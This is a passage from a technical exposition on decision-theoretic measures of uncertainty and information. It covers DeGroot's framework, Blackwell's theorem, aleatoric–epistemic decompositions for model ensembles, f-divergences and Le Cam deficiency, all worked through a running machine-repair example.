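DeGroot worked out the gap for three losses. Under squared error, it is the square of the change in the mean. Under logarithmic loss, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(θ) log(p(θ)/q(θ)), for a prior q and a posterior p. When the task is to name the true state, it is the posterior probability of the new best guess minus that of the old one.

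DeGroot also proved that, for every measure of this kind, the expected information from two successive observations is the expected information from the first plus that from the second. Earlier writers had thought that only the Kullback–Leibler divergence had this property. For example, an owner at p = 0.1 who runs the test and then has an expert open up the machine gains, on average, 0.36 from the test and 0.44 from the expert. The sum is C(0.1) = 0.8, the value of going straight to the expert.

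A better experiment gives more information on average, but it may be less likely to give any. In an example adapted from the same paper, a gauge shows a number between 0 and 3 if the machine is faulty and between 1 and 4 if it is sound, with all numbers in the range equally likely. Two times out of three, the reading lies between 1 and 3 and reveals nothing, but otherwise it reveals the state. Someone who hears only whether the reading was above 2 always learns a little. At p = 0.5, the expected fall in entropy is 0.23 for the full reading and 0.06 for hearing only whether it was above 2.

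### Which measures come from a decision

Frankel and Kamenica call a measure of uncertainty valid if it equals the cost of uncertainty in some decision problem, and a measure of information valid if it equals the value of news in some decision problem. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) presents these definitions as a foundation for functions such as entropy, which people often use as "pure" measures of uncertainty without saying why the uncertainty matters.

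Frankel and Kamenica's theorem about uncertainty, given in the previous section, has two conditions, concavity and a value of zero at certainty. C meets both, but U fails the second. Frankel and Kamenica do not consider the theorem a substantial contribution because it restates the known link between concave functions and decision problems.

Their theorem about information is new. Let d(p,q) be the amount of information in news that moves a belief from q to p. It is valid exactly when it meets three conditions:

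- News that leaves the belief unchanged contains no information.
- No news contains a negative amount of information.
- If someone observes two signals in turn, the expected total does not depend on their order.

The third condition is the hardest to satisfy. It applies to the expected total because, if the total had to be the same for every pair of results, only the measure that is always zero would satisfy all three conditions.

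The distance between the prior and the posterior meets the first two conditions but not the third. Suppose the owner starts at p = 0.1 and measures information by how far the fault probability moves. If the expert comes first, there is a 10% chance that it moves by 0.9 and a 90% chance that it moves by 0.1, an average of 0.18. The test then adds nothing. If the test comes first, it moves the fault probability by 0.126 on average, and the expert then moves it by another 0.140 on average. The total is about 0.27, roughly 50% more than when the expert comes first, although the owner ends up with the same knowledge.

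No other metric works either. A metric is a measure of distance that is symmetric, is zero only between identical points, and never makes a detour shorter than the direct route. For a valid measure, the expected total from two signals seen in turn must equal the expected information from seeing both at once. Suppose the second signal sometimes cancels the first and returns the owner to the original belief. In that case, seeing both at once counts as zero, but a metric gives a positive total for the two steps. On every other path, the two steps add up to at least as much as the direct move, so the metric's expected total is too high. A valid measure also gives a positive total when the signals cancel, but it offsets this by counting two steps in the same direction as less than the direct move. With squared distance, for example, two steps of 0.1 count for 0.02 and one step of 0.2 counts for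 0.04.

A measure of uncertainty and a measure of information are coupled if, for every prior and every experiment, the expected fall in uncertainty equals the expected information. Frankel and Kamenica prove that two valid measures are coupled exactly when they come from the same decision problem. This is also equivalent to d being a Bregman divergence of C:

d(p,q) = C(q) + ∇C(q)·(p − q) − C(p)

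Here ∇C(q) is a supergradient of C at q, so d is the gap between the tangent at q and the graph of C in DeGroot's picture. The formula gives the information measure for any valid measure of uncertainty. Conversely, C(q) is the expected information from learning the state. At p = 0.1, learning that the machine has a fault is worth 8 to the owner and learning that it is sound is worth nothing, so C(0.1) = 0.1 × 8 = 0.8.

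Entropy therefore goes with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and variance with the squared change in the mean. If uncertainty is measured by entropy but information by squared distance, the expected information generally does not equal the expected reduction in uncertainty. With two states, a smooth measure of information can be matched to a measure of uncertainty only if its second derivative with respect to the posterior does not depend on the prior. The measure (p − q)² passes this test because its second derivative is 2, but (p − q)⁴ fails because its second derivative is 12(p − q)².

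Suppose the owner pays an inspector for each report in proportion to how far it moves the fault probability. An inspector who can open up the machine would earn more by running the cheap test first and reporting the findings in two stages. Frankel and Kamenica show that, among payments that are never negative and are zero for no news, the valid measures of information are exactly those that never reward delay. Even a valid measure only makes the inspector indifferent to delay, because any payment that strictly rewards promptness in one case rewards delay in another.

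Another use is to test whether people revise their beliefs correctly. Augenblick and Rabin proposed adding up the squared changes in someone's probability until the truth is known. For a person who starts at 0.1 and follows Bayes' rule, the total should average 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. A higher average over many machines would mean that the person's beliefs move too much. Frankel and Kamenica point out that every coupled pair of measures gives such a test. The squared version weights movements across every threshold equally, while a test based on the owner's losses would count only movements across 0.2.

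### Ginebra's objection

Distance is not a valid measure of information in Frankel and Kamenica's sense, but some statisticians use it as one. Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, accepts distance as a measure and concludes that the information in an experiment is not always a reduction in uncertainty.

Ginebra's main requirement is that a measure never rank an experiment below a noisier version of itself. The average of any convex function of the posterior meets this requirement, even if the function depends on the prior. One example is the average distance between prior and posterior, which is 0.126 for the machine test at p = 0.1.

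We can write this number as a fall in uncertainty, but only with a peculiar measure of uncertainty. If h is the fault probability, the function is

2 × min(0.9h, 0.1(1 − h))

This measure of uncertainty is 0.18 before the test and averages 0.054 after it, a reduction of 0.126. But it peaks at h = 0.1, where this owner starts, and would have to peak at 0.3 for an owner who started there. Ginebra argues that a measure of uncertainty should be greatest at a belief that people agree represents the most uncertainty, whatever their own priors, and doubts that DeGroot would have accepted a measure without this property. He concedes that if any non-negative concave function that is zero at certainty can count as a measure of uncertainty, all of his measures fit DeGroot's definition.

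The dispute is more about words than mathematics. The peculiar function is twice the Bayes risk of a repair decision whose threshold is 0.1, so the distance measures the test's value to someone who is exactly undecided beforehand. But the decision changes whenever the prior does, which is why the totals of 0.18 and 0.27 disagreed. Distance is therefore suitable for comparing tests at a single prior, but not for adding up information over several tests.

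Ginebra agrees with DeGroot that the information in a single observation should never be negative, and that finding out one was too certain is worthwhile. He also suggests using the amount of information as a check. If a result contains far more information than expected from the experiment, either the result was unusually informative or something was wrong with the prior or with the assumed probabilities of the results.

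### Average uncertainty and disagreement

Divergence also measures the harm from a mistaken belief. If the correct probability is p and someone uses the Bayes act for q, their expected loss is

U(p) + D(p,q)

For the owner in an earlier example who acts on a fault probability of 0.1 when it is really 0.5, this is 2 + 3 = 5.

Machine learning researchers use this equation to analyse predictions. They often train several models for the same task, called an ensemble, and average what the models predict. Suppose one model gives the owner's machine a fault probability of 0.05 and another gives it 0.35, and the owner trusts them equally. The average is 0.2, where the Bayes risk is 2. The models' own Bayes risks are 0.5 and 2, which average 1.25. The remaining 0.75 comes from their disagreement:

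2 = 1.25 + 0.75

To see why, suppose the owner repairs the machine, which is a Bayes act at 0.2. If the second model is right, this is the best choice. If the first is right, leaving the machine alone would have had an expected loss of only 0.5, so the repair loses 1.5 more than necessary. The average of 0 and 1.5 is 0.75. (Leaving the machine alone, the other Bayes act at 0.2, gives the same average.) In general, if the models' predictions are qᵢ and their average is q̄,

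U(q̄) = average of U(qᵢ) + average of D(qᵢ, q̄)

The last term is DeGroot's information in an imaginary experiment that reveals which model is right. Researchers usually call the average of U(qᵢ) "aleatoric" uncertainty, meaning it comes from chance, and the disagreement "epistemic" uncertainty, meaning it comes from a lack of knowledge. The split between them depends heavily on the loss.

| Loss | Total | Average uncertainty | Disagreement |
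|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's losses | 2 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Owner's avoidable losses | 1.6 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Logarithmic | 0.500 | 0.423 | 0.077 |
| Squared error | 0.16 | 0.1375 | 0.0225 |

Disagreement makes up 47% of the owner's cost of uncertainty but only about 15% of the entropy. The first two rows show that the unavoidable cost of repairs falls entirely under average uncertainty. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) makes the general point that a loss that depends only on the outcome shifts the Bayes risk but not the divergence. Comparing the sizes of average uncertainty and disagreement therefore means little until someone has decided which costs to include.

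*Decomposing and Assessing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Wind Power Forecasting* (2026) applies the equation to wind power forecasts, with variance as the measure of uncertainty. Gruber (2025), in *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores*, derives a related decomposition for strictly proper losses and applies it to programs that generate images, audio and text.

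*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) adds a term for the extra loss from reporting something other than the average prediction. If the owner reports the first model's 0.05 instead of 0.2, the expected squared error rises by (0.2 − 0.05)² = 0.0225, from 0.16 to 0.1825. The paper calls this increase the deployment gap and counts it as epistemic.

*Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) instead divides the Bayes risk. One part, the specification term, comes from a variable that the model's input does not determine. In the earlier example of the two workshops, this part is the 0.5 by which the Bayes risk would fall, on average, if the owner learned which workshop supplied the machine. The owner could remove this part by checking the label, but not by collecting more data about fault rates.

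### Does the split work in practice?

If the two parts measure different things, they should be useful for different tasks. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression Using Proper Scoring Rules* (Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2025) tested this with four losses on ensembles that predict a number by giving a mean and a variance. It measured disagreement between pairs of models.

One task was to recognize unfamiliar inputs. The models were trained to read a four-digit number from a picture of four handwritten digits, then tested on both this kind of picture and others. The score was the probability that an unfamiliar picture received a higher uncertainty than a familiar one, so guessing would give 0.5. Disagreement scored about 0.82 under all four losses, and average uncertainty scored 0.71.

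The total worked best for deciding which predictions to discard as unreliable. On a scale where lower is better, it scored about 0.32 under every loss, compared with 0.36 for average uncertainty. Disagreement ranged from 0.33 under squared error to 0.51 under the quadratic score, a loss for predicted densities. A third task was to choose which examples to label next. Under logarithmic loss, disagreement had an average rank of 13.9 among the methods, average uncertainty 19.1 and random choice 20.5, though the ranks varied a good deal. Under the quadratic score, average uncertainty had a rank of 31.1, much worse than random choice.

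Results for classification are less encouraging. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) reports that average uncertainty and disagreement were almost perfectly correlated for an ensemble trained on ImageNet-1k, a large collection of labelled photographs. It also cites evidence that the two are about equally good at detecting unfamiliar inputs and at predicting where human labellers differ. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) describes the same coupling in programs that outline objects in images, and measures it by checking whether the part that theory recommends for a task does better than the other.

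A high correlation between the two estimates does not by itself prove that the split has failed. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) discusses a benchmark in which their rank correlation was at least 0.88 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. It argues that good models would also produce such a correlation if the hard cases were the ones they had learned least about. A better check is to change one source of uncertainty and see whether the estimate of the other stays the same. However, the paper adds that no current method fully passes the benchmark's checks.

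The problem is partly arithmetic. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows that with a finite number of models, many combinations of average entropy and disagreement are impossible. If two models give an average fault probability of 0.01, they disagree most when one gives 0 and the other 0.02. The average entropy is then 0.049 and the disagreement only 0.007. With a hundred models, one could give a probability of 1 and the rest 0, and the whole entropy of 0.056 would be disagreement. The decomposition must therefore attribute most of a small, confident ensemble's uncertainty to chance, whatever its cause. Christensen and colleagues find that larger ensembles reduce this problem. The limit on small ensembles helps explain why disagreement tends to vanish as individual models grow larger and more confident.

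A deeper objection, made by Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2024) in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, is that disagreement only estimates how much uncertainty more data would remove, and that the error can be large. Suppose the machine's true fault probability is 0.5. With enough data, both of the owner's models would move to 0.5, where the Bayes risk is still 2, so the reduction of 0.75 suggested by their disagreement would not happen. Had both models started at 0.05, there would have been no disagreement, yet more data would have raised the Bayes risk from 0.5 to 2. Bickford Smith and colleagues would drop the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" and derive each measure from a decision and its loss, as DeGroot did.

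Alamri and colleagues respond by adding a third term, grounding, which is the divergence between the average prediction and the truth. In the second-to-last example, the average prediction is 0.2 and the truth is 0.5, so under squared error the grounding term is 0.09, four times the disagreement. Calculating it requires knowing the truth, so they tested the idea on an artificial classification problem with known probabilities.

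A neural network trained on few examples was overconfident and far from the truth. With more examples, its uncertainty rose towards the correct level and its predictions improved. A simpler model, which could only separate the two classes with a straight line, stayed more uncertain than it should have been however much data it received. Very small networks, with one or two hidden units, were also too uncertain, even with 20,000 examples. Making the networks larger removed this extra uncertainty, although by the usual reading it would be aleatoric because more data could not remove it. With only 200 examples, though, the largest networks became overconfident again.

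Alamri and colleagues conclude that calling uncertainty reducible makes sense only if one says whether more data, a larger model or more computing time would reduce it. Defenders of the aleatoric-epistemic distinction accept much of this. Sale and colleagues (2026) hold that the distinction is sound but relative to a stated set-up, so the same uncertainty can be aleatoric in one set-up and epistemic in another. On this view, the owner's 1.25 is the part that would remain if one of the two models were right and the owner found out which.

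## Comparing experiments by the uncertainty they remove

The information in an experiment depends on the prior and the uncertainty function, so different people can rank the same experiments differently, as can one person at different priors. Suppose the owner can choose one of two new tests. The sensitive test is positive for every faulty machine and half of the sound ones. The specific test is positive for half of the faulty machines and none of the sound ones. The table gives the owner's expected Bayes risk.

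| Prior | No test | After the sensitive test | After the specific test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

At p = 0.2, both tests leave an expected loss of 1.2. With the sensitive test, the owner repairs 60% of machines and misses no faults, so the whole loss comes from repairs. With the specific test, repairs account for 0.2 of the loss and missed faults for 1. At p = 0.1 the sensitive test is worthless, because even a positive result raises the fault probability only to 0.18, and the owner leaves the machine alone. The specific test is worthless at p = 0.4, where the owner still repairs after a negative result because the fault probability falls only to 0.25.

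Other comparisons give the same ranking for every decision maker. Take the earlier test, which detects 90% of faults and clears 80% of sound machines, and suppose a loose wire flips its result one time in ten. The test is then positive for 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of faulty machines and for 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26% of sound ones. At p = 0.2, a positive result adds 0.744 to the expected Bayes risk and a negative one adds 0.36, so the total rises from 0.88 to 1.104. No decision maker would do better with the loose wire than without it, whatever the prior.

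### Blackwell's theorem

The loose wire is an example of noise that does not depend on the state. In general, let N(y|x) be the probability that noise turns result x into result y. Experiment X is above experiment Y in the Blackwell order if some table of such probabilities reproduces Y in every state θ:

P(y|θ) = Σₓ N(y|x)P(x|θ)

In DeGroot's terms, Blackwell's theorem says that this is possible exactly when X leaves no more expected uncertainty than Y for every concave function U and every prior p:

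E[U(p_X)] ≤ E[U(p_Y)]

QuantEcon points out that if the inequality holds for every concave U at one prior that gives every state positive probability, it holds at every other prior too.

One direction has a short proof. Let mₓ be the joint weights for result x, which are p(θ)P(x|θ) for each state. Multiplying the definition by p(θ) shows that the joint weights for a noisy result y are a sum of these:

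m_y = Σₓ N(y|x)mₓ

The homogeneous extension U⁺ is superadditive, so

U⁺(m_y) ≥ Σₓ N(y|x)U⁺(mₓ)

Now add up over all the results y. For each x, the probabilities N(y|x) sum to one, which leaves

Σ_y U⁺(m_y) ≥ Σₓ U⁺(mₓ)

The left side is the expected uncertainty after Y and the right side is the expected uncertainty after X.

The noise moves beliefs towards the prior. At p = 0.2 with sound wiring, the probability of a fault is 0.53 after a positive result and 0.03 after a negative one. With the loose wire, it is 0.44 after a positive reading, which is the average of those two numbers weighted by the chances, given that reading, that the true result was positive or negative. The proof can also be put in terms of actions, because someone who has X can add the noise themselves and follow any rule designed for Y, so they can always do at least as well as someone who has Y.

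The converse is harder to prove because the theorem requires a single noise table that works for every decision problem. If X is at least as good as Y in every problem, then some way of using X does as well as Y in each one, but that way may differ from problem to problem. In *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, Börgers (2023) proves the converse for finitely many states and results by turning the question into a game between two players, following a treatment by Blackwell and Girshick.

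The first player, the challenger, assigns a loss between 0 and 1 to every combination of a state and a result of Y. The second player, the imitator, chooses a noise table that turns results of X into imitations of Y's results. With all states equally likely, the imitator pays the challenger the expected loss from the imitations minus the expected loss from the genuine results.

Suppose first that the imitator knows the losses before choosing. The losses define a decision problem in which the action is to name a result of Y. The imitator can name the best result of Y after each result of X. By assumption, this does at least as well as anything one could do with Y, including naming the result Y gave. The payment is therefore zero or less.

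The payment is linear in each player's choice, so the game has an equilibrium, and the imitator does as well choosing first as choosing second. A single noise table therefore keeps the payment at or below zero whatever losses the challenger picks. If this table made some result more likely in some state than it is under Y, the challenger could assign a loss of 1 to that result in that state and 0 everywhere else, and collect a positive payment. So no result is more likely under the imitation in any state. Since the probabilities in each state add up to one under both the imitation and Y, they must be equal, and the table reproduces Y.

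In 1951, Blackwell could prove the converse only for two states and left the general case open. In his 1953 paper, he credited Charles Stein and Seymour Sherman with proving the converse for experiments with finitely many results, and then removed that restriction.

The order does not depend on using priors or on having decisions to make. The 1951 paper shows that judging experiments by their expected loss in the worst state, without a prior, gives the same order if every set of actions is considered. Pruss (2025), a philosopher, starts from accuracy and counts one experiment as at least as good as another for answering a set of questions if it does at least as well under every proper scoring rule. This also leads to a comparison over all convex functions of the posterior, which Pruss traces to Blackwell.

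An experiment can gain noise or lose detail without becoming less informative about the state. On the gauge described earlier, readings between 1 and 3 reveal nothing and all others reveal the state. Someone who records only whether the reading was below 1, between 1 and 3, or above 3 can simulate a full reading by drawing a random number from the recorded range. The record and the reading are therefore equivalent in the Blackwell order. Statisticians call such a record a sufficient statistic.

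One experiment can be a noisy version of another even when this isn't obvious. Suppose two instruments give normally distributed readings with a known mean, and the standard deviation is θ for one and θ² for the other. According to *Comparison of Experiments and Information Measures*, the second is more informative about θ than the first, because a higher power of θ always gives the better experiment.

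### Two kinds of error

With two states, one can check the Blackwell order on a graph. The horizontal axis shows the share of sound machines that get a false alarm, and the vertical axis shows the share of faults missed. The earlier test is at (0.2, 0.1). Ignoring the test and never repairing gives (0, 1), while always repairing gives (1, 0). Mixing the test with these two rules gives every point on the segments that join it to (0, 1) and (1, 0). Those segments form the test's line, and one test is above another in the Blackwell order when its line is nowhere higher than the other's. Blackwell meant this comparison when he described the two-state case in terms of errors of the first and second kinds.

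The loose wire moves the test to (0.26, 0.18), meaning 26% false alarms and 18% missed faults. With good wiring, an owner who accepted 26% false alarms would miss only about 9% of faults, so the loose wire makes the test worse. The sensitive test is at (0.5, 0) and the specific test at (0, 0.5), and their lines cross where both error rates are one third. Neither line is above the other everywhere, so some decision makers would prefer the sensitive test and others the specific one.

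The warning light, at (0.1, 0.2), and the earlier test also cross at p = 0.2, where both leave an expected Bayes risk of 0.88. An owner with a slightly lower prior should choose the light, and one with a slightly higher prior should choose the test.

### Rankings from one uncertainty function

The Blackwell order ranks two experiments only if one is at least as good as the other in every decision problem, including problems that nobody faces. Feldman instead fixes the uncertainty function U and varies only the prior. X is at least as informative as Y with respect to U if, at every prior, X leaves no more expected uncertainty than Y. Most functions still leave some pairs unranked. With the owner's Bayes risk, for example, the sensitive test leaves less expected uncertainty than the other test at p = 0.4 but more at p = 0.1. Feldman characterizes the functions that rank every pair of experiments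 and the changes to a function that preserve its ranking.

With two states, √(p(1 − p)) is a function that ranks every pair. Its homogeneous extension is √(fs), so the expected uncertainty after an experiment is

√(p(1 − p)) × Σₓ √(P(x|faulty)P(x|sound))

The sum does not involve the prior, so whichever experiment has the smaller sum is at least as good at every prior. For the sensitive test, the sum is √(1 × 0.5) + √(0 × 0.5) = 0.707. The specific test, the earlier test and the warning light have the same sum, so by this measure all four are equally informative at every prior. The loose wire raises the sum to 0.827.

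The owner's function is at the opposite extreme. It ranks two tests of the machine only when Blackwell's order does. Apart from the unavoidable cost of repairs, the owner's expected loss after an experiment is

Σₓ min(8pP(x|faulty), 2(1 − p)P(x|sound))

Doubling the prior odds of a fault therefore has the same effect on the comparison of tests as doubling the loss from missing the fault. Comparing two tests at every prior thus amounts to comparing them for every repair threshold, and when there are only two states, that is enough to compare them for every concave function.

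The same argument applies to the bystander who names the machine's state, although the bystander has a different threshold. The owner and the bystander therefore rank the same pairs in Feldman's sense, but they can disagree at a particular prior. At p = 0.4, the bystander's error rate is 0.3 with the sensitive test and 0.2 with the specific one, so the bystander prefers the specific test, which is worthless to the owner.

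The ranking of these two tests by entropy also depends on the prior. At p = 0.2, the sensitive test reduces entropy from 0.50 to 0.38 and the specific test reduces it to 0.31, but at p = 0.8 the two reduced values are swapped. A test that provides more information by Shannon's measure may therefore be worse for a given decision, although a test that is above another in the Blackwell order never provides less information.

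### Losses that choose the same experiment

A stricter question is when two uncertainty functions rank all experiments alike at each prior. The answer is that one must be a positive multiple of the other plus a linear function of the belief:

U₁(p) = aU₂(p) + Σ b(θ)p(θ), with a > 0

In expected utility theory, two utility functions rank all lotteries alike only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. A similar argument applies here because an experiment is a lottery over posterior beliefs. Adding a linear function of beliefs to a measure of uncertainty also leaves the ranking unchanged, because the function cancels out of the information, as it did for the cost of uncertainty.

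Duchi, Khosravi and Ruan (2016) apply this condition to machine learning in *Multiclass Classification, Information, Divergence, and Surrogate Risk*. A classifier often cannot use all the data. For example, a remote sensor may be able to send only one bit, so engineers must choose both what the sensor sends and how the classifier interprets it. Each option for what to send is an experiment. If the engineers train the whole system with a surrogate loss, the surrogate should lead them to choose the same experiment as the loss they care about would.

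Suppose half of all machines are faulty, and the aim is to judge whether a machine is faulty with as few errors as possible. One sensor reports the result of the sensitive test. The other is right 80% of the time, whether or not the machine is faulty.

| Loss | With the sensitive test | With the 80% sensor | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 0.25 | 0.20 | 80% sensor |
| Hinge loss | 0.50 | 0.40 | 80% sensor |
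| Logistic loss | 0.477 | 0.500 | Sensitive test |

Choosing the sensor with the lower logistic loss leads to more errors. The usual guarantees do not prevent this. Under them, a program with low enough logistic loss will name the likelier state given the data it receives, but they assume that the data are fixed and that the program can use any rule. Duchi and colleagues prove that a surrogate with such a guarantee keeps it for every menu of sensors and every distribution of the data if and only if its Bayes risk satisfies the equation above. The hinge loss satisfies it because its Bayes risk is twice the bystander's. Nguyen and others had already shown that, with two classes, essentially only losses like the hinge loss keep the guarantee in this way. Duchi and colleagues extend the result to any finite number of classes.

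This standard is demanding because the guarantee must hold for every possible set of sensors. Someone who knows which few sensors are available can compare them directly, and using the logistic loss to choose among those may well give the right choice.

### Who gains more from information

One can also hold the experiments fixed and compare the people who use them. The difference between what two decision makers gain from an experiment is itself a DeGroot information:

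I(X,p;U₁) − I(X,p;U₂) = I(X,p;U₁ − U₂)

By DeGroot's theorem, this is non-negative for every experiment and every prior exactly when U₁ − U₂ is concave. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Making Information More Valuable*, states the result in terms of utility, so the difference must be convex, and calls it "at best a modest contribution" because others had published very similar results. The paper mainly studies which changes to a decision problem make information more valuable.

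Some new options make information more useful, because the owner can do more with it. Suppose the owner can also replace the machine, for a loss of 1 if it is faulty and 6 if it is sound. Replacement is the best choice when p is above 0.8. The change in U is zero up to that point and then falls linearly to −1 at p = 1. This change is concave, so every experiment is worth at least as much as before. At p = 0.2, the value of perfect information rises from 1.6 to 1.8.

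The adjustment described earlier, with losses (4, 1), lowers U only between p = 1/7 and p = 1/3, by up to 0.4, and the change in U is not concave. The value of perfect information at p = 0.2 falls from 1.6 to 1.2, because an owner who can adjust the machine loses less by not knowing its state. But the sensitive test, which was worthless at p = 0.1, is now worth 0.15 there, because a positive result leads the owner to adjust the machine.

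Whitmeyer gives a medical example in which a doctor treats an injured hand that may be sprained, broken, or broken with the bone out of place. At first the doctor can only do nothing or put on a cast. Adding surgery, which is best only when the doctor is confident of the worst injury, makes all information at least as valuable as before. Adding gentle exercises can make some information less valuable, because exercises are better than both original options when the doctor is unsure. Even weak evidence would have helped a doctor who was undecided between the original two, but now the doctor ignores evidence unless it is strong enough to make another treatment better than exercises.

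Removing options cannot make information more valuable in this sense unless all the removed options, or all the remaining ones, were already dominated. A regulator who bans a compromise treatment to encourage doctors to order more tests may therefore succeed at some priors, but the ban will reduce the value of some tests at others.

### Distances between distributions of results

So far, the comparisons have looked at what an experiment does to beliefs. With two states, one can instead ask how different the results look in one state and in the other. Let P(x) be the probability of result x if the machine is faulty and Q(x) its probability if the machine is sound. An f-divergence is an average of the form

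D_f(P,Q) = Σₓ Q(x) f(P(x)/Q(x))

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. (A limit takes care of results that are impossible for a sound machine.) It is zero when the two distributions are the same and never negative.

DeGroot information always has this form. By definition,

I(X,p;U) = U(p) − Σₓ U⁺(pP(x), (1 − p)Q(x))

Homogeneity allows us to take Q(x) outside U⁺, and since the Q(x) sum to one, we can bring U(p) inside the sum. Writing r for the ratio P(x)/Q(x), the result is an f-divergence with

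f(r) = U(p) − U⁺(pr, 1 − p)

This function is convex because U⁺ is concave, and f(1) = U(p) − U(p) = 0. For the owner at p = 0.2, it is f(r) = 2 − min(0.4r + 1.6, 2r). The earlier test has a ratio of 4.5 after a positive result and 0.125 after a negative one, so its information is 0.2 × (−1.4) + 0.8 × 1.75 = 1.12, as before. Since f is convex, the average is higher when the ratio varies more. This fits Ginebra's view that measuring an experiment's information amounts to measuring how much its likelihood ratios vary.

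The bystander's task leads to the best-known f-divergence. At p = 0.5 the bystander's function is f(r) = ½ max(0, 1 − r), and the information is

½ Σₓ max(0, Q(x) − P(x))

The sum is the total variation distance, TV(P,Q), which is the greatest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same set of results. (Some writers define it as twice this.) For the earlier test, the distance is 0.7, so the bystander's error rate falls by 0.35, from 0.5 to 0.15.

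Other uncertainty functions lead to other standard distances. The table shows four of them for the two sensors from the previous example, at p = 0.5. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of P and Q from their midpoint, the squared Hellinger distance is 1 − Σ √(P(x)Q(x)), and the triangular discrimination is the sum of (P(x) − Q(x))²/(P(x) + Q(x)).

| Uncertainty function | Information at p = 0.5 | Sensitive test | 80% sensor |
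|---|---|---|---|
| min(p, 1 − p) | ½ × total variation | 0.250 | 0.300 |
| p(1 − p) | ⅛ × triangular discrimination | 0.083 | 0.090 |
| Entropy | Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.216 | 0.193 |
| √(p(1 − p)) | ½ × squared Hellinger distance | 0.146 | 0.100 |

van Rooyen notes that, conversely, every f-divergence comes from some loss and prior. (For a few, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence itself, the loss has to be unbounded.) Choosing a distance between distributions therefore means choosing a decision problem, whether or not one has it in mind.

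Knowing one distance still restricts the values the others can take. Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Generalised Pinsker Inequalities*, use the fact that every f-divergence is a weighted mixture of the f-divergences for single-threshold decisions. Knowing the bystander's risk at p = 0.5 restricts the risk at every other threshold, because the risk is concave in the prior. From this they derive the best possible lower bounds on many divergences, given the total variation. For example, a test with a total variation of 0.6 must have a Jensen–Shannon divergence of at least 0.193. The 80% sensor has exactly this value, so no test with which the bystander errs 20% of the time at p = 0.5 removes less entropy.

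Blackwell's theorem implies that noise cannot increase any f-divergence, which information theorists call the data processing inequality. With two states, the converse also holds, so if every f-divergence is at least as great for X as for Y, then X is above Y.

With three states, comparing the states two at a time is not enough to compare experiments. Suppose a machine has a faulty motor, has a faulty pump, or is sound, with equal probability. One inspector always rules out one of the two false states, chosen at random. A second inspector names the true state half the time and otherwise learns nothing. If the owner already knew that the state was one of a particular pair, either inspector would settle the question half the time, so every f-divergence between a pair of states is the same for both inspectors. But an owner who has to name the true state would be wrong half the time with the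 first inspector and a third of the time with the second. An owner who has to name a false state would never be wrong with the first inspector and would be wrong one time in six with the second.

To remedy this, Duchi and colleagues use a divergence that takes all the distributions at once. Its f is a convex function of several ratios, each the probability of a result in one state divided by its probability in a reference state. With this divergence, the derivation above works for any finite number of states.

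### Experiments that are almost as good

Blackwell's order ranks X above Y only if adding noise to X reproduces Y exactly, so a tiny discrepancy can leave two experiments unranked. The statistician Lucien Le Cam asked how closely X with added noise can imitate Y. The error of a noise table is the total variation distance between the imitation and Y in each state, averaged over the prior. The deficiency of X relative to Y is the smallest error that any noise table achieves. It is zero if X is above Y.

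At p = 0.2, the best way to imitate the specific test using the sensitive test is to report a negative result every time. This matches the specific test for sound machines, but the probability of a positive result differs by 0.5 for faulty ones, so the sensitive test's deficiency relative to the specific test is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. In the other direction, the best imitation keeps every positive result from the specific test and changes half of the negative ones to positives. This matches the sensitive test for sound machines, but faulty ones test positive 75% of the time instead of always, so the deficiency is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05.

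By Le Cam's randomization theorem, the deficiency of X relative to Y is at most ε exactly when, in every decision problem with that prior, the expected Bayes risk after X exceeds that after Y by at most ε times the problem's spread. The spread is the greatest difference between two losses in the same state.

One half of the theorem follows from imitation, since someone with X can add the best noise and act as if they had Y. In each state, this shifts probability equal to the total variation distance, and each unit shifted raises the expected loss by at most the spread. Van Rooyen proves the other half by the same kind of exchange as in the imitation game. Setting ε to zero then gives the hard direction of Blackwell's theorem.

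The bound is tight for some decision maker. The bystander has a spread of 1 and, at p = 0.2, an error rate of 0.2 with the sensitive test and 0.1 with the specific one, a difference of 0.1. The specific test does worse by the full 0.05 for someone who loses 1 from a missed fault and ⅛ from a needless repair. For most decision makers the bound is loose. The test with the loose wire has a deficiency of about 0.054 relative to the original at p = 0.2. The owner's spread is 8, so by the theorem the wire raises the owner's expected Bayes risk by at most 0.43. The actual rise is 0.224.

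The larger of the two deficiencies between a pair of experiments behaves like a distance, provided the prior rules out no state and experiments that can reproduce each other count as the same. Le Cam wanted such a distance to say when a simple summary of the data is approximately sufficient, meaning that using it instead of the full data adds little risk in any decision.

Le Cam's theory has had less influence than Blackwell's. In *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments*, Reid and Williamson (2009) observe that researchers have worked out the deficiency in very few examples, and they attribute the theory's limited impact to its abstract formulation. The calculation is routine for experiments with finitely many states and results, because van Rooyen shows that finding the best noise table is then a linear programming problem.

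## Choosing experiments and deciding when to stop

An owner who can test a machine several times has to choose each test in light of the earlier results and decide when to stop. DeGroot studied how to minimize the expected uncertainty after a fixed number of experiments, and how to reach a set level of uncertainty in the fewest experiments on average. The examples below assume that the results of different experiments are independent given the state.

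### A fixed number of experiments

The first problem can be solved by working backwards from the end. Let U₀ be the uncertainty function U, and for k = 1, 2, and so on, define

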